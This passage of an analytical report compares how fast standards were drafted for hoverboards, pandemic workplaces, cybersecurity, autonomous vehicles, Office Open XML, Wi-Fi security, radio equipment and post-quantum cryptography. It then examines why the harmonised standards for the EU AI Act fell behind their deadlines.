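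No regulator required anyone to follow the guidance. BSI and ISO made it free to read, which probably encouraged employers to use it, but there are no figures on how many did. ISO said in 2020 that the committee could later turn it into a full standard. The committee never did, and the PAS reaches its six-year limit in December 2026.

### A year to organise what companies already did

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and water systems. President Obama ordered it on 12 February 2013, after repeated intrusions and after Congress had failed to pass a cybersecurity law. Congress had disagreed mainly about how companies and government should share information, how to protect privacy, and whether companies that shared information should be protected from lawsuits, according to Reed Smith's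 *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2013).

The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency, 240 days to write a preliminary cybersecurity framework and a year to finish it. The order told NIST to use existing consensus standards "to the fullest extent possible" and gave agencies no new power to regulate. Companies that might have fought a binding rule for years therefore had much less reason to fight the framework.

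Two weeks later, NIST asked companies which standards they used and how well those standards worked. More than 270 replied. NIST staff sorted the answers, took them to a workshop, and on 1 July published what amounted to an annotated outline. They had a full draft by 28 August, six and a half months after the order. The official preliminary version came out on 29 October, 19 days late, and the final version on 12 February 2014, the day it was due. By then, according to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, the agency had held five workshops with more than 3,000 attendees and received 15,000 comments.

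Anyone could take part, so it is hard to name a group that NIST left out. But nobody outside the government had a vote. NIST listened to the objections and then decided what to write, so the framework is not a consensus standard in the strict sense.

Getting organizations to adopt the framework was harder than drafting it. The order called for incentives, and a further order in 2017 made the framework compulsory for federal agencies, as Help Net Security's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* reports, but it remained voluntary for private companies. Eight years after the framework was published, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only three of the 16 infrastructure sectors and had taken no steps to do so in nine. In the water sector, the use of recommended controls rose by about 32 per cent at 146 utilities, but those utilities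 had asked for an assessment, so they were probably keener than most.

### A standard with no pass mark

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 26 April, Mike Wagner of Edge Case Research, which specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, spoke at a UL event. Deborah Prince, who managed standards projects at UL, then began talking to him about writing a safety standard. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to that conversation.

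Nobody knew what test a driverless car should have to pass. Companies were using different sensors and software, and none had sold such cars in large numbers. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, therefore chose to standardise the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Other fields, such as medical devices, already used them.

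Most of the standard's 281 pages list things that the argument may have to cover, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a freshly paved road. These range from mandatory to recommended, and a company has to address only the ones that matter for its vehicle, as Koopman told Mobility Engineering. The draft that went to a vote required companies to report at least how often their object-recognition software misses a real object and how often it detects one that isn't there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the draft did not prescribe the tests.

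UL 4600 does not specify how good those rates must be. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) says that it contains no pass or fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the person who writes the safety case must also define what "safe" means. Two companies could both conform even if one defined it as killing people no more often than human drivers do and the other as killing people a tenth as often. An independent assessor must check the argument, but the assessor may be an employee of the company, and the company does not have to publish the safety case.

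UL had a draft by March 2019, while it was still forming the panel that would vote on it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). It released a draft for review in October. The 31 panel members came from Uber, Nissan, Intel, an insurer, the US Department of Transportation, universities and elsewhere, and they dealt with hundreds of comments. UL published the agreed standard on 1 April 2020, 23 months after the first conversation. The panel included one consumer advocacy organisation, but no pedestrian group appears in the published accounts, although a pedestrian's death preceded the project.

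Uber had reasons to join early, since it had developed its own safety case framework, which it published in July 2019 while the panel was working. No federal rule yet requires anyone to follow UL 4600, but governments have begun to adopt its underlying idea. In April 2026 California finalised rules that include stricter safety-case requirements for all manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A bill in Congress would supply the pass mark that the panel left out. It would require makers of automated trucks to show that their trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones, as UL Standards & Engagement reports.

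### Provisional documents for cars

ISO's committee on road vehicles sometimes publishes a publicly available specification (PAS) to get a text out before a full standard. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, deals with faults, such as a sensor that stops working. But a camera that works perfectly can still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. As cars acquired automatic braking and lane keeping, the committee wrote ISO/PAS 21448 to cover such hazards and published it in 2019. It built on the concepts of ISO 26262, and most of the experts who worked on it came from carmakers and their suppliers.

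Engineers began working with the PAS before the full standard was finished. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposed combining it with ISO 26262 and a cybersecurity standard to organise machine learning development for cars. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to follow the PAS, since they sell to a small number of large carmakers. The committee spent about three more years on the full standard, ISO 21448, which appeared in 2022 and gave more attention to highly automated driving. Even so, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient on its own when the car is in charge instead of the driver.

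ISO used the same route for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and was published in 2024. The document extends the approach of the two earlier standards to components that engineers train on data. If it remains a PAS, it will expire in 2030 at the latest.

### The dates side by side

For the two car documents, the table counts from the publication of the PAS.

| Document | Start | First usable text | Agreed text | Time taken |
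|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 2272 | Late 2015 | Early February 2016 | 21 November 2016 | About 2 months to the outline, a year to the standard |
| ISO/PAS 45005 | Spring 2020 at BSI, about September at ISO | May 2020, from BSI | 15 December 2020, as a PAS | 3 months at ISO, 7 from BSI's first version |
| NIST framework | 12 February 2013 | 28 August 2013, as a draft | 12 February 2014, without a vote | 12 months |
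| UL 4600 | 26 April 2018 | October 2019, as a draft | 1 April 2020 | 23 months |
| ISO 21448 | – | 2019, as a PAS | 2022 | About 3 years from PAS to standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | – | 2024, as a PAS | No full standard yet | – |

Only UL 2272 and UL 4600 reached a full consensus text within two years. The UL panel for each had to agree on a text for one or two countries and did not have to go through ISO's rounds of voting by national bodies.

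### Which conditions recur

The first four episodes are well enough documented to compare.

| Condition | UL 2272 | ISO/PAS 45005 | NIST framework | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow scope | Yes | No | No | No |
| Known remedies | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Few |
| One drafter or a small group | Yes | Yes, for the first text | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful buyer or regulator | Yes | No | For federal agencies | No |
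| Provisional text in use | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every fast standard in the table followed visible harm and had a single early drafter, but so did some slow ones. The first American robot safety standard came seven years after Robert Williams's death, and ISO 10218 took ten years to rewrite, although the work started from a finished American text. According to ITUC, unions have wanted an international convention on biological hazards at work since 1993. In March 2021, at the height of the pandemic, the International Labour Organization agreed to put one on its agenda for 2024 and 2025. The pandemic led to ISO/PAS 45005 in three months, but it did much less to speed up a treaty that would bind the countries that ratified it.

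A narrow scope was neither necessary nor sufficient for speed. The specification for collaborative robots was also narrow, but it had to wait for measurements, whereas UL's engineers had the remedy for hoverboards in an existing standard.

A powerful regulator mattered most after drafting. UL had already finished its outline when the CPSC sent its letter, which gave every importer and shop a reason to follow the outline within weeks. Nothing similar happened with the NIST framework, which private companies could ignore.

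These documents differ most clearly from the slow ones in how little people had to settle before publication. UL postponed the negotiation over hoverboards until the outline was in use. The pandemic guide only made recommendations. NIST avoided the liability disputes that had stopped Congress, and the UL 4600 panel let each company decide what level of safety was acceptable. By contrast, the committees for ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 had to agree on numbers that could mean a manufacturer had to redesign its product. The quick projects also needed almost no evidence time, and they avoided or deferred much of the agreement time.

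### The hurried projects that left less of a record

These episodes are well known partly because they worked. BSI and ISO issued announcements about a document finished in record time, and UL promoted UL 4600 as standards work "keeping pace with emerging industries". An organisation has little reason to announce that an urgent project stalled. If many stalled projects also had a visible harm and a small drafting group, those conditions are less useful than they appear in the table.

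A second ISO pandemic project may show how such cases get overlooked. Alongside ISO/PAS 45005, ETUC's leaflet of November 2020 listed ISO 41017 as "coming soon". This was a guide to managing epidemics in workplace buildings, which another ISO committee was writing. The accounts of ISO's record speed mention only ISO/PAS 45005. ISO 41017 may have moved at a normal pace, but it would still be a useful comparison because it was a response to the same emergency.

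The European standards for the AI Act are a clearer failure. The European Commission formally requested them with a deadline of April 2025, and the committees missed it. They had about as long as UL 4600 took. But their requirements had to satisfy a law, so the committees could not leave the acceptable level of risk entirely to each company. One failure can't establish the cause, but it shows that urgency and a powerful regulator are not enough to get standards written on time.

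### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The procedures needed to write frontier AI standards quickly already exist. ISO and IEC can publish a PAS or a technical specification, and UL Standards & Engagement's *ULSE ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) has a chapter on provisional requirements. A small group could write a first draft from the safety policies that AI companies have written for themselves, much as the UL 4600 panel could draw on Uber's framework.

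The harm from AI is only partly visible. The 52 burnt scooters led engineers to one component, but AI incidents have not shown which part of a frontier model needs fixing. The most serious feared harms may also come too suddenly for a committee to learn from smaller ones first.

A committee could write a standard quickly if it covered a problem with known remedies. To stop thieves from copying its model, for example, a developer can use access controls, logging and other measures that the NIST framework already organises. A standard for reporting incidents could also be written quickly, because companies in other industries have long experience of doing so. A limit on how often a model may deceive its users would take longer, because there is no accepted way to measure deception across all the situations in which people use the model, and no remedy that reliably reduces it.

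For those harder problems, UL 4600 is the closest precedent. A committee could list the hazards that a safety argument must cover and require developers to make that argument for their models, without first agreeing on a test. As with cars, the weakness would be that each developer would define "safe" for itself and could have its own employee check the argument. A regulator could later require an outside assessor and a safety threshold, if it knew what threshold to set.

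Frontier AI also has no counterpart to the CPSC's letter. The CPSC could call a whole class of products defective because it already had power over consumer goods, and because retailers and customs officers could check whether a scooter had a certificate. Companies mostly deliver frontier models over the internet, without going through customs or retailers, and the buyers are too varied for any one group to insist on a standard. A government that wanted quick adoption would have to give some authority similar power over developers.

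## What has haste cost in quality, and what has slowness cost?

UL's hoverboard rules and BSI's pandemic guide came out quickly, but their speed doesn't show how good they were. Signs of a poor standard are errors found after publication, corrections from the committee, a regulator's refusal to accept parts of the text, the need for a new edition soon afterward, and harm to people that the text should have prevented.

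Each of these signs can mislead. A standard that nobody uses will attract few error reports. ISO has never corrected the preliminary contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, although newer measurements suggest that several are too high. An early revision may mean that the first edition was bad, or that the committee published a stopgap and replaced it as promised. Harm matters most for a safety standard, but it is the hardest sign to use, because someone has to estimate what harm a better text would have prevented.

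### Office Open XML: five days for 1,027 responses

Office Open XML, the file format behind modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, shows what happens when a very large text goes through ISO quickly, though it is not a safety standard. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry standards organisation, which published it in December 2006. Ecma then submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology under a "fast track", in which an outside organisation's finished text goes straight to the vote on a draft standard. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the paper in which the heads of ISO and IEC later described what happened.

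National bodies had no committee draft to comment on. They had 30 days to point out conflicts with existing standards, then five months to study thousands of pages and vote. One group of compatibility settings took up 120 pages. The draft failed in September 2007, with approval from 53 per cent of participating members (two-thirds was required) and 74 per cent of all national bodies (75 per cent was required).

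The national bodies also sent 3,522 comments, according to *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008), an account from Microsoft. Ecma grouped them into 1,027 responses, most of which proposed a change to the text. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle the responses, which at seven hours a day allowed about two minutes for each.

Microsoft said the delegates discussed 189 responses, while South Africa's national body said 67. South Africa may have counted differently, since 143 of the 189 concerned a single topic. Even by Microsoft's count, more than four-fifths of the responses went undiscussed. The delegates agreed on a voting procedure for the rest, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, and used it to accept 825 of them. South Africa compared this to writing a "blank cheque" for the text's authors.

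Discussion improved the text where there was time for it. Thirty-three national bodies had asked for dates to follow ISO's own date standard, and the meeting agreed by 19 votes to three. Delegates also separated the features meant for new documents from those needed only to reproduce old ones. A proper debate would probably have found more problems in the responses that were not discussed. Lai (2008) reported in *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting was flawed* that Frank Farance, who led the American delegation, expected "hundreds of defects" in the result. Alex Brown, who ran the meeting, replied that it had followed the rules. Both could be right, because the rules mostly govern how members vote, not whether the text is sound.

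The national bodies then had until 29 March to change their votes, and they did so without seeing a complete text that included the changes. Support rose to 75 per cent of participating members and 86 per cent of all national bodies, which was enough to approve the standard. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC called the complaint about the missing text "correct but irrelevant", because members were deciding on the original draft and the list of agreed changes. The two organisations' boards declined to take the appeals further, and the standard came out in November 2008.

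ISO and IEC issued corrections in 2010 and new editions in 2011, 2012 and 2016. A second edition within three years is early for ISO, though the number of editions does not show how serious the defects were. The episode also damaged trust. In its appeal, South Africa complained that international organisations were increasingly using the joint committee's procedures to bypass consensus. It also objected that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and produce block votes.

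Patrick Durusau, who edited the specification for a rival format, offered the best defence of the outcome. Parts of the text made him "wince", but he argued that rejecting it would deprive governments and ordinary users of a say in the next version. That is a reason to accept a flawed text only if the committee later repairs it, and the later editions suggest that it did, at least in part.

The fast track saved less time than its name suggests. The project took 23 months from submission to publication, and UL 4600 took just as long from first conversation to publication. The delegates would have needed about 22 more days of meetings to discuss every response at the pace Microsoft described, or about 72 more by South Africa's count.

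### Wi-Fi: a partial fix for equipment already in use

Haste worked much better when engineers had to replace the security system for wireless networks. The original system, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was part of the 1997 Wi-Fi standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Everyone on a network shared one 40-bit key, which stayed the same until someone retyped it on every device. In 2001 several research papers showed how an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work out the key. On a busy company network this could take only hours, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Protected Access* (2003). The papers also led to software tools for breaking WEP, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) told the press.

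An IEEE group was already writing a replacement, 802.11i, and expected to finish around September 2003. The Wi-Fi Alliance is the industry association that certifies Wi-Fi products. Its chair at the time, Dennis Eaton, called the wait for 802.11i "a little too long" in InternetNews' *WPA*. In October 2002 the Alliance announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), which it had built from parts of the unfinished draft.

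The Alliance kept the parts that most existing equipment could run after a software update, and left out those that needed new hardware or were not ready. WPA had 128-bit keys that changed with every packet of data, a check for tampering, and a proper way to identify users. It lacked the stronger AES cipher planned for 802.11i and a secure way for a device to move quickly between access points. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) certified the first products on 29 April 2003.

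The IEEE approved 802.11i in June 2004, about nine months later than Eaton had expected. WPA therefore gave owners who installed it better security about 14 months before the full standard existed. The Alliance warned that a network that let old WEP devices connect alongside new ones was no more secure than one using WEP alone.

The Alliance was promoting its own product when it said that WPA fixed every known weakness in WEP, but the claim held up reasonably well. In 2008 the researchers Martin Beck and Erik Tews published an attack on WPA's encryption that let an intruder read short packets and forge a few, without recovering the key. By then the Alliance had for more than two years required new certified products to support the full standard, which replaced the interim WPA.

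### EN 18031: a fast text that the Commission accepted in part

The EN 18031 standards cover the cybersecurity of radio equipment that connects to the internet, including toys, baby monitors, wearable devices and equipment that handles payments. Under EU rules adopted in October 2021, such equipment had to protect networks, personal data and users' money from 1 August 2024. On 5 August 2022, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the first harmonised standards on these requirements, due by 30 September 2023, less than 14 months later.

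Manufacturers soon worried about the dates. Euro Security's *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA* (2023) reports that Euralarm, a trade association for the fire and security industry, called the drafting "extremely fast" in April 2023 but still wanted the law postponed. CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine more months. In July, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) moved the legal date to 1 August 2025, on the ground that complying without standards would be "very cumbersome".

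The standards passed their Formal Vote by July 2024 despite a negative assessment from the consultants who check drafts against EU law, according to *EN 18031 Standard Wins Formal Vote despite failing HAS Assessment* (2024) by Kiwa, a testing firm. Kiwa said the texts needed to be clearer about which products each requirement covered and how to test it.

The European Commission cited all three parts in January 2025, but with restrictions. One was a formality. The explanatory sections give no presumption of conformity because they contain no requirements. The other restrictions concerned real gaps, which *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) explains.

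| What a manufacturer could do under the standard | The Commission's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let users go without a password (all three parts) | This leaves the risk of unauthorised access | No presumption for products that offer this option |
| Give a toy or childcare device access controls that may not work with parental control (Part 2) | Without parental control, the same risk remains | No presumption unless a parent or guardian can control access |
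| Secure the updates of payment equipment by any one of several methods (Part 3) | No single method is enough to protect financial assets | No presumption on this point, whatever the design |

The third restriction burdens manufacturers the most. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* says that an outside body must assess any payment product to which the clause on updates applies. Under the other two restrictions, a manufacturer can assess its own product if it avoids the option that the Commission rejected.

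There is only weak evidence that the short deadline caused these gaps. These consultants find most drafts non-compliant, so a bad assessment is normal even for standards that took much longer. The committee may also have left the password option open on purpose, to suit many kinds of product, in which case an extra year might not have changed its mind.

The restrictions also saved time. The Commission excluded the weak clauses instead of refusing the standards until the committee had rewritten them. This gave most manufacturers a usable text two and a half years after the request and six months before the law applied. For harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC write themselves, drafting took an average of 3.1 years in 2024, and submission and citation took another 1.2, according to their *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026).

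Speed turned out to matter because a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will replace these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) ends them on 11 December 2027, and the Commission then plans to remove the citations. The standards will have supported the law for about 28 months. At the average pace, the Commission would have cited them in late 2026, leaving about a year of use.

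### Post-quantum cryptography: slow, but in time

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption used on the internet. No such computer existed in December 2016, when NIST asked cryptographers around the world for replacement methods. NIST ran a public competition instead of convening a consensus committee. Teams submitted designs, anyone could try to break them, and NIST chose the winners after several rounds.

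Hall, Mundahl and Park explain the reasoning behind this kind of openness in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). An attacker may find a weakness even if no one has published it, so it is safer to have many people look for weaknesses and publish what they find, usually after allowing time for repairs.

In 2022 this scrutiny eliminated two candidates. Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had been public for more than four years by then, so a competition that ended after three years might have standardized a broken design.

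NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call for submissions. The latest revision of ISO 10218 took equally long. Researchers are still looking for weaknesses in the candidates in a further round for signatures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with the company's AI, that significantly weakens one candidate, HAWK. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The discovery harmed no users because no working system used HAWK.

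On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. NIST had started work on them early because of quantum computers, so they were ready when the companies found these weaknesses.

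The evidence and agreement behind the standards came in time, but adoption was late. More than two years after publication, both companies still expected to need several more years to move their own systems. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records that three days earlier they had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in backing the US government's call to move faster.

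### What people lose while they wait

Delay costs companies money. Before WPA, many large companies protected their wireless networks with virtual private networks and other products bought separately. Adam Leon Smith writes in a newsletter on AI standards that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments before the Commission cited EN 18031. He also cites the European cement standard, whose revision has taken more than a decade and led the industry to look for ways around it.

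Private solutions can also become hard to replace. According to Higgins's *WPA*, waiting another year or two for 802.11i risked letting the market choose a solution itself or split into incompatible ones. In the 1980s the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Later programs copied the mistake so that old spreadsheets would still give the same results, and more than twenty years later national delegations at the Geneva meeting on Office Open XML had to allow for it in an international standard.

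The number of people harmed during a delay is rarely known. When the European Commission consulted on postponing its radio rules, some respondents objected that insecure devices were already on sale and needed urgent action, according to the memorandum accompanying its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023). Nobody appears to have counted the break-ins or frauds that the extra year allowed.

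Hoverboard fires give a rough estimate of the harm that waiting would have done. The CPSC received reports of 52 fires in the 79 days before its letter, about two every three days. If it had waited another 277 days for UL's consensus edition before acting, there would have been about 180 more fires at the same rate. The true number would probably have been lower, since shops and buyers were already growing wary, but waiting would still have done far more harm than it did with industrial robots, where fences kept protecting people while the committee argued.

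A simple calculation shows when an interim standard is worth having. Suppose a hazard causes the same amount of harm every month. An interim text would prevent half of it and could appear 14 months before the full standard, which would prevent 90 per cent. The interim text then saves

0.5 × 14 = 7 months' worth of harm.

But writing it may distract the committee and delay the full standard by d months. During that time, people have the weaker protection instead of the stronger, which costs

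(0.9 − 0.5) × d = 0.4d.

The loss exceeds the gain only if d is more than 17.5 months. Even a mediocre stopgap is therefore usually worthwhile if its replacement follows soon. If the stopgap removes the pressure to finish the full standard, the loss keeps growing.

### Which kinds of haste did the damage

Office Open XML had a huge scope, and its procedure left out the early rounds of comment, so the text drew more comments than the meetings could handle. A text a fifteenth of the size would have produced about 70 responses, which five days of meetings could have handled even by South Africa's count. Alternatively, the usual committee drafts would have given delegates months to work through comments on the full text. A committee short of time therefore does better to narrow the standard's scope than to shorten its review.

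The Wi-Fi Alliance did narrow the scope, taking only the parts of the draft that were ready and that existing equipment could use, while the IEEE was already working on the rest. The Alliance could also make manufacturers move on by refusing to certify new products that supported only the old version. Labeling a standard interim does little good without a commitment to replace it, as the unchanged limits in ISO/TS 15066 show.

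EN 18031 is a less certain case. A tight deadline produced a mostly usable text, but only because an outside reviewer looked for gaps and the Commission was willing to accept it in part. If the Commission had cited the standards without restrictions, a manufacturer could have sold an internet-connected toy with no parental control and still had the presumption of conformity.

Starting early was the only approach that allowed thorough review and still delivered the text in time. This is easier in cryptography than in most fields, because people knew decades ahead what a quantum computer could do and everyone can agree when an attack has succeeded. A committee on frontier AI could also start early, but for many of the harms it worries about, it would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

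## What happened to the standards for the EU AI Act?

CEN and CENELEC started early on standards for the EU's AI Act, setting up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the law. The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Their providers must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21 had to turn these duties into requirements that a company can follow and an inspector can check.

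The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission amended the request to extend the deadline to August. The committee missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. No draft written for the request had reached the public Enquiry by the August deadline.

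### One standard cited, the rest in draft

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to finish. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the requirements, from designing them to reporting serious incidents. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which ETUC, the European trade union confederation, helps to run for the committee. The Enquiry lasted from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

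CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's citation to 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the request and nearly 18 months after the first deadline.

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. A company that follows the standard can show that its procedures are in order, but it still has no cited standard for showing that its AI system is accurate or secure enough.

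The other standards were all still in development in October 2026, and the table lists the main ones. The dates for cybersecurity come from CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and most of the dates for logging come from its *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Planned Enquiry | Actual Enquiry | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
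| EN 18286 | Quality management | – | 30 October 2025 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Soon after mid-December 2025 | May 2026 | German consultation closed 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 February 2025, later 23 January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |

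The risk management draft went out for comment in Finland on 10 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's consultation on a German and English version began only in September.

The committee also split up the logging standard, which in late 2025 was to cover transparency and human oversight as well. Transparency is now in a second part and human oversight in a third, on which German experts could comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The split lets the committee finish the easier parts first, but a provider needs all three.

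These standards cover only high-risk systems. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models and instead points developers to a code of practice.

### Why the drafts were late

The committee had no final legal text for more than half the time it was given. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, but the Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, about 14 months into the 23-month period. The experts could prepare general material in the meantime, but a harmonised standard has to match particular articles of a law, and those articles were still under negotiation.

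In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. These are early questions for a drafting group, so the standards were probably far from finished.

Part of the trouble was a mismatch between the AI Act and the ISO and IEC standards that JTC 21 had hoped to adopt or adapt. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, looked like the obvious base for quality management, but it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, software that wrongly rejects one insurance claim in a thousand may do the insurer little harm but could cause a rejected claimant to lose their home.

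Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work by more than a year. An expert on both committees told the group that large American technology companies had pushed hard to use the international standard. JTC 21 eventually went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the law and replacing the rest. Some interviewees suspected that the companies had delayed on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The group offers no document or named witness showing that any company acted on this motive.

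The quality management standard lost a year to the dispute and still finished first, so the dispute cannot explain why the other standards are even later. Quality management already had plenty of established practice to build on. The draft has annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality standard that factories and offices have followed for decades.

The cybersecurity group had much less to build on. It had to write requirements against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so the system learns the wrong thing. According to its draft, defences are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows a provider to use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This clause lets the committee publish before defences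 have matured, but two providers can follow the same standard and have quite different protection.

The committee also had to apply product safety methods to fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked the group, "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?"

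A laboratory can measure how hard a robot hits a hand, but a committee writing a standard for software that ranks job applicants would have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's success rates is acceptable. It would also have to decide whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar qualifications. Courts and parliaments usually settle such questions, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

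According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft risk management standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. UL 4600 left the level open in much the same way, but JTC 21 also needs the Commission to accept its text.

The working group had a lot to review even without a number to agree on. ETUC reported in the newsletter's next issue that by December 2025 the group was completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would fill 33 two-hour meetings. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the full committee's meeting in Copenhagen the month before.

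Yet the Commission told that meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible for the delays. Both can be true, because commenting on a draft takes far less work than writing one. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Adding members to such a committee may produce more comments without producing more text.

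The changing law probably explains most of the first missed deadline, since no group could finish a legal standard without knowing the law. It explains much less of the delay after July 2024. By then the missing methods, the disputes over rights and the shortage of people able to write the text mattered more, though nobody has measured how many months each added.

### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the two organisations' committees, postponed any new JTC 21 project that was not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards.

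Two weeks later, at a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards changed the procedure itself. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the new route:

1. A small group of experts who are already active in the committee finishes the six most delayed drafts.
2. Each draft goes to its working group "for information and final comments".
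3. The draft goes to the usual public Enquiry and vote.
4. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a Formal Vote. The committee then deals with the Enquiry comments in the next edition, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

The Commission also decided to assess every requested standard before the Enquiry, so that the committee would hear about legal problems while it could still fix them. Commission staff would do this work instead of the outside consultants who usually check harmonised standards.

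Experts normally reach consensus partly by arguing within the working group as it writes the text, and partly by revising the text after the Enquiry. The new route removed both steps. A national body that found a serious mistake at the Enquiry now had to choose between voting against the whole standard, which risked more delay, and voting for it, which left the mistake in place until the next edition.

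Several people who lead the drafting of the standards objected and asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual way of building consensus, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. They had a personal stake, since the small group would take over part of their work, but they were also among those who knew best which disagreements remained.

CEN and CENELEC publicly defended the decision, calling the measures exceptional and temporary. They argued that the small group would only help with drafting, that the working groups would still see every text, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who feared being shut out, but a weaker one to the complaint about consensus, because a right to comment is worth less if the committee can publish before responding to comments. The chair of JTC 21 later worked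 with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

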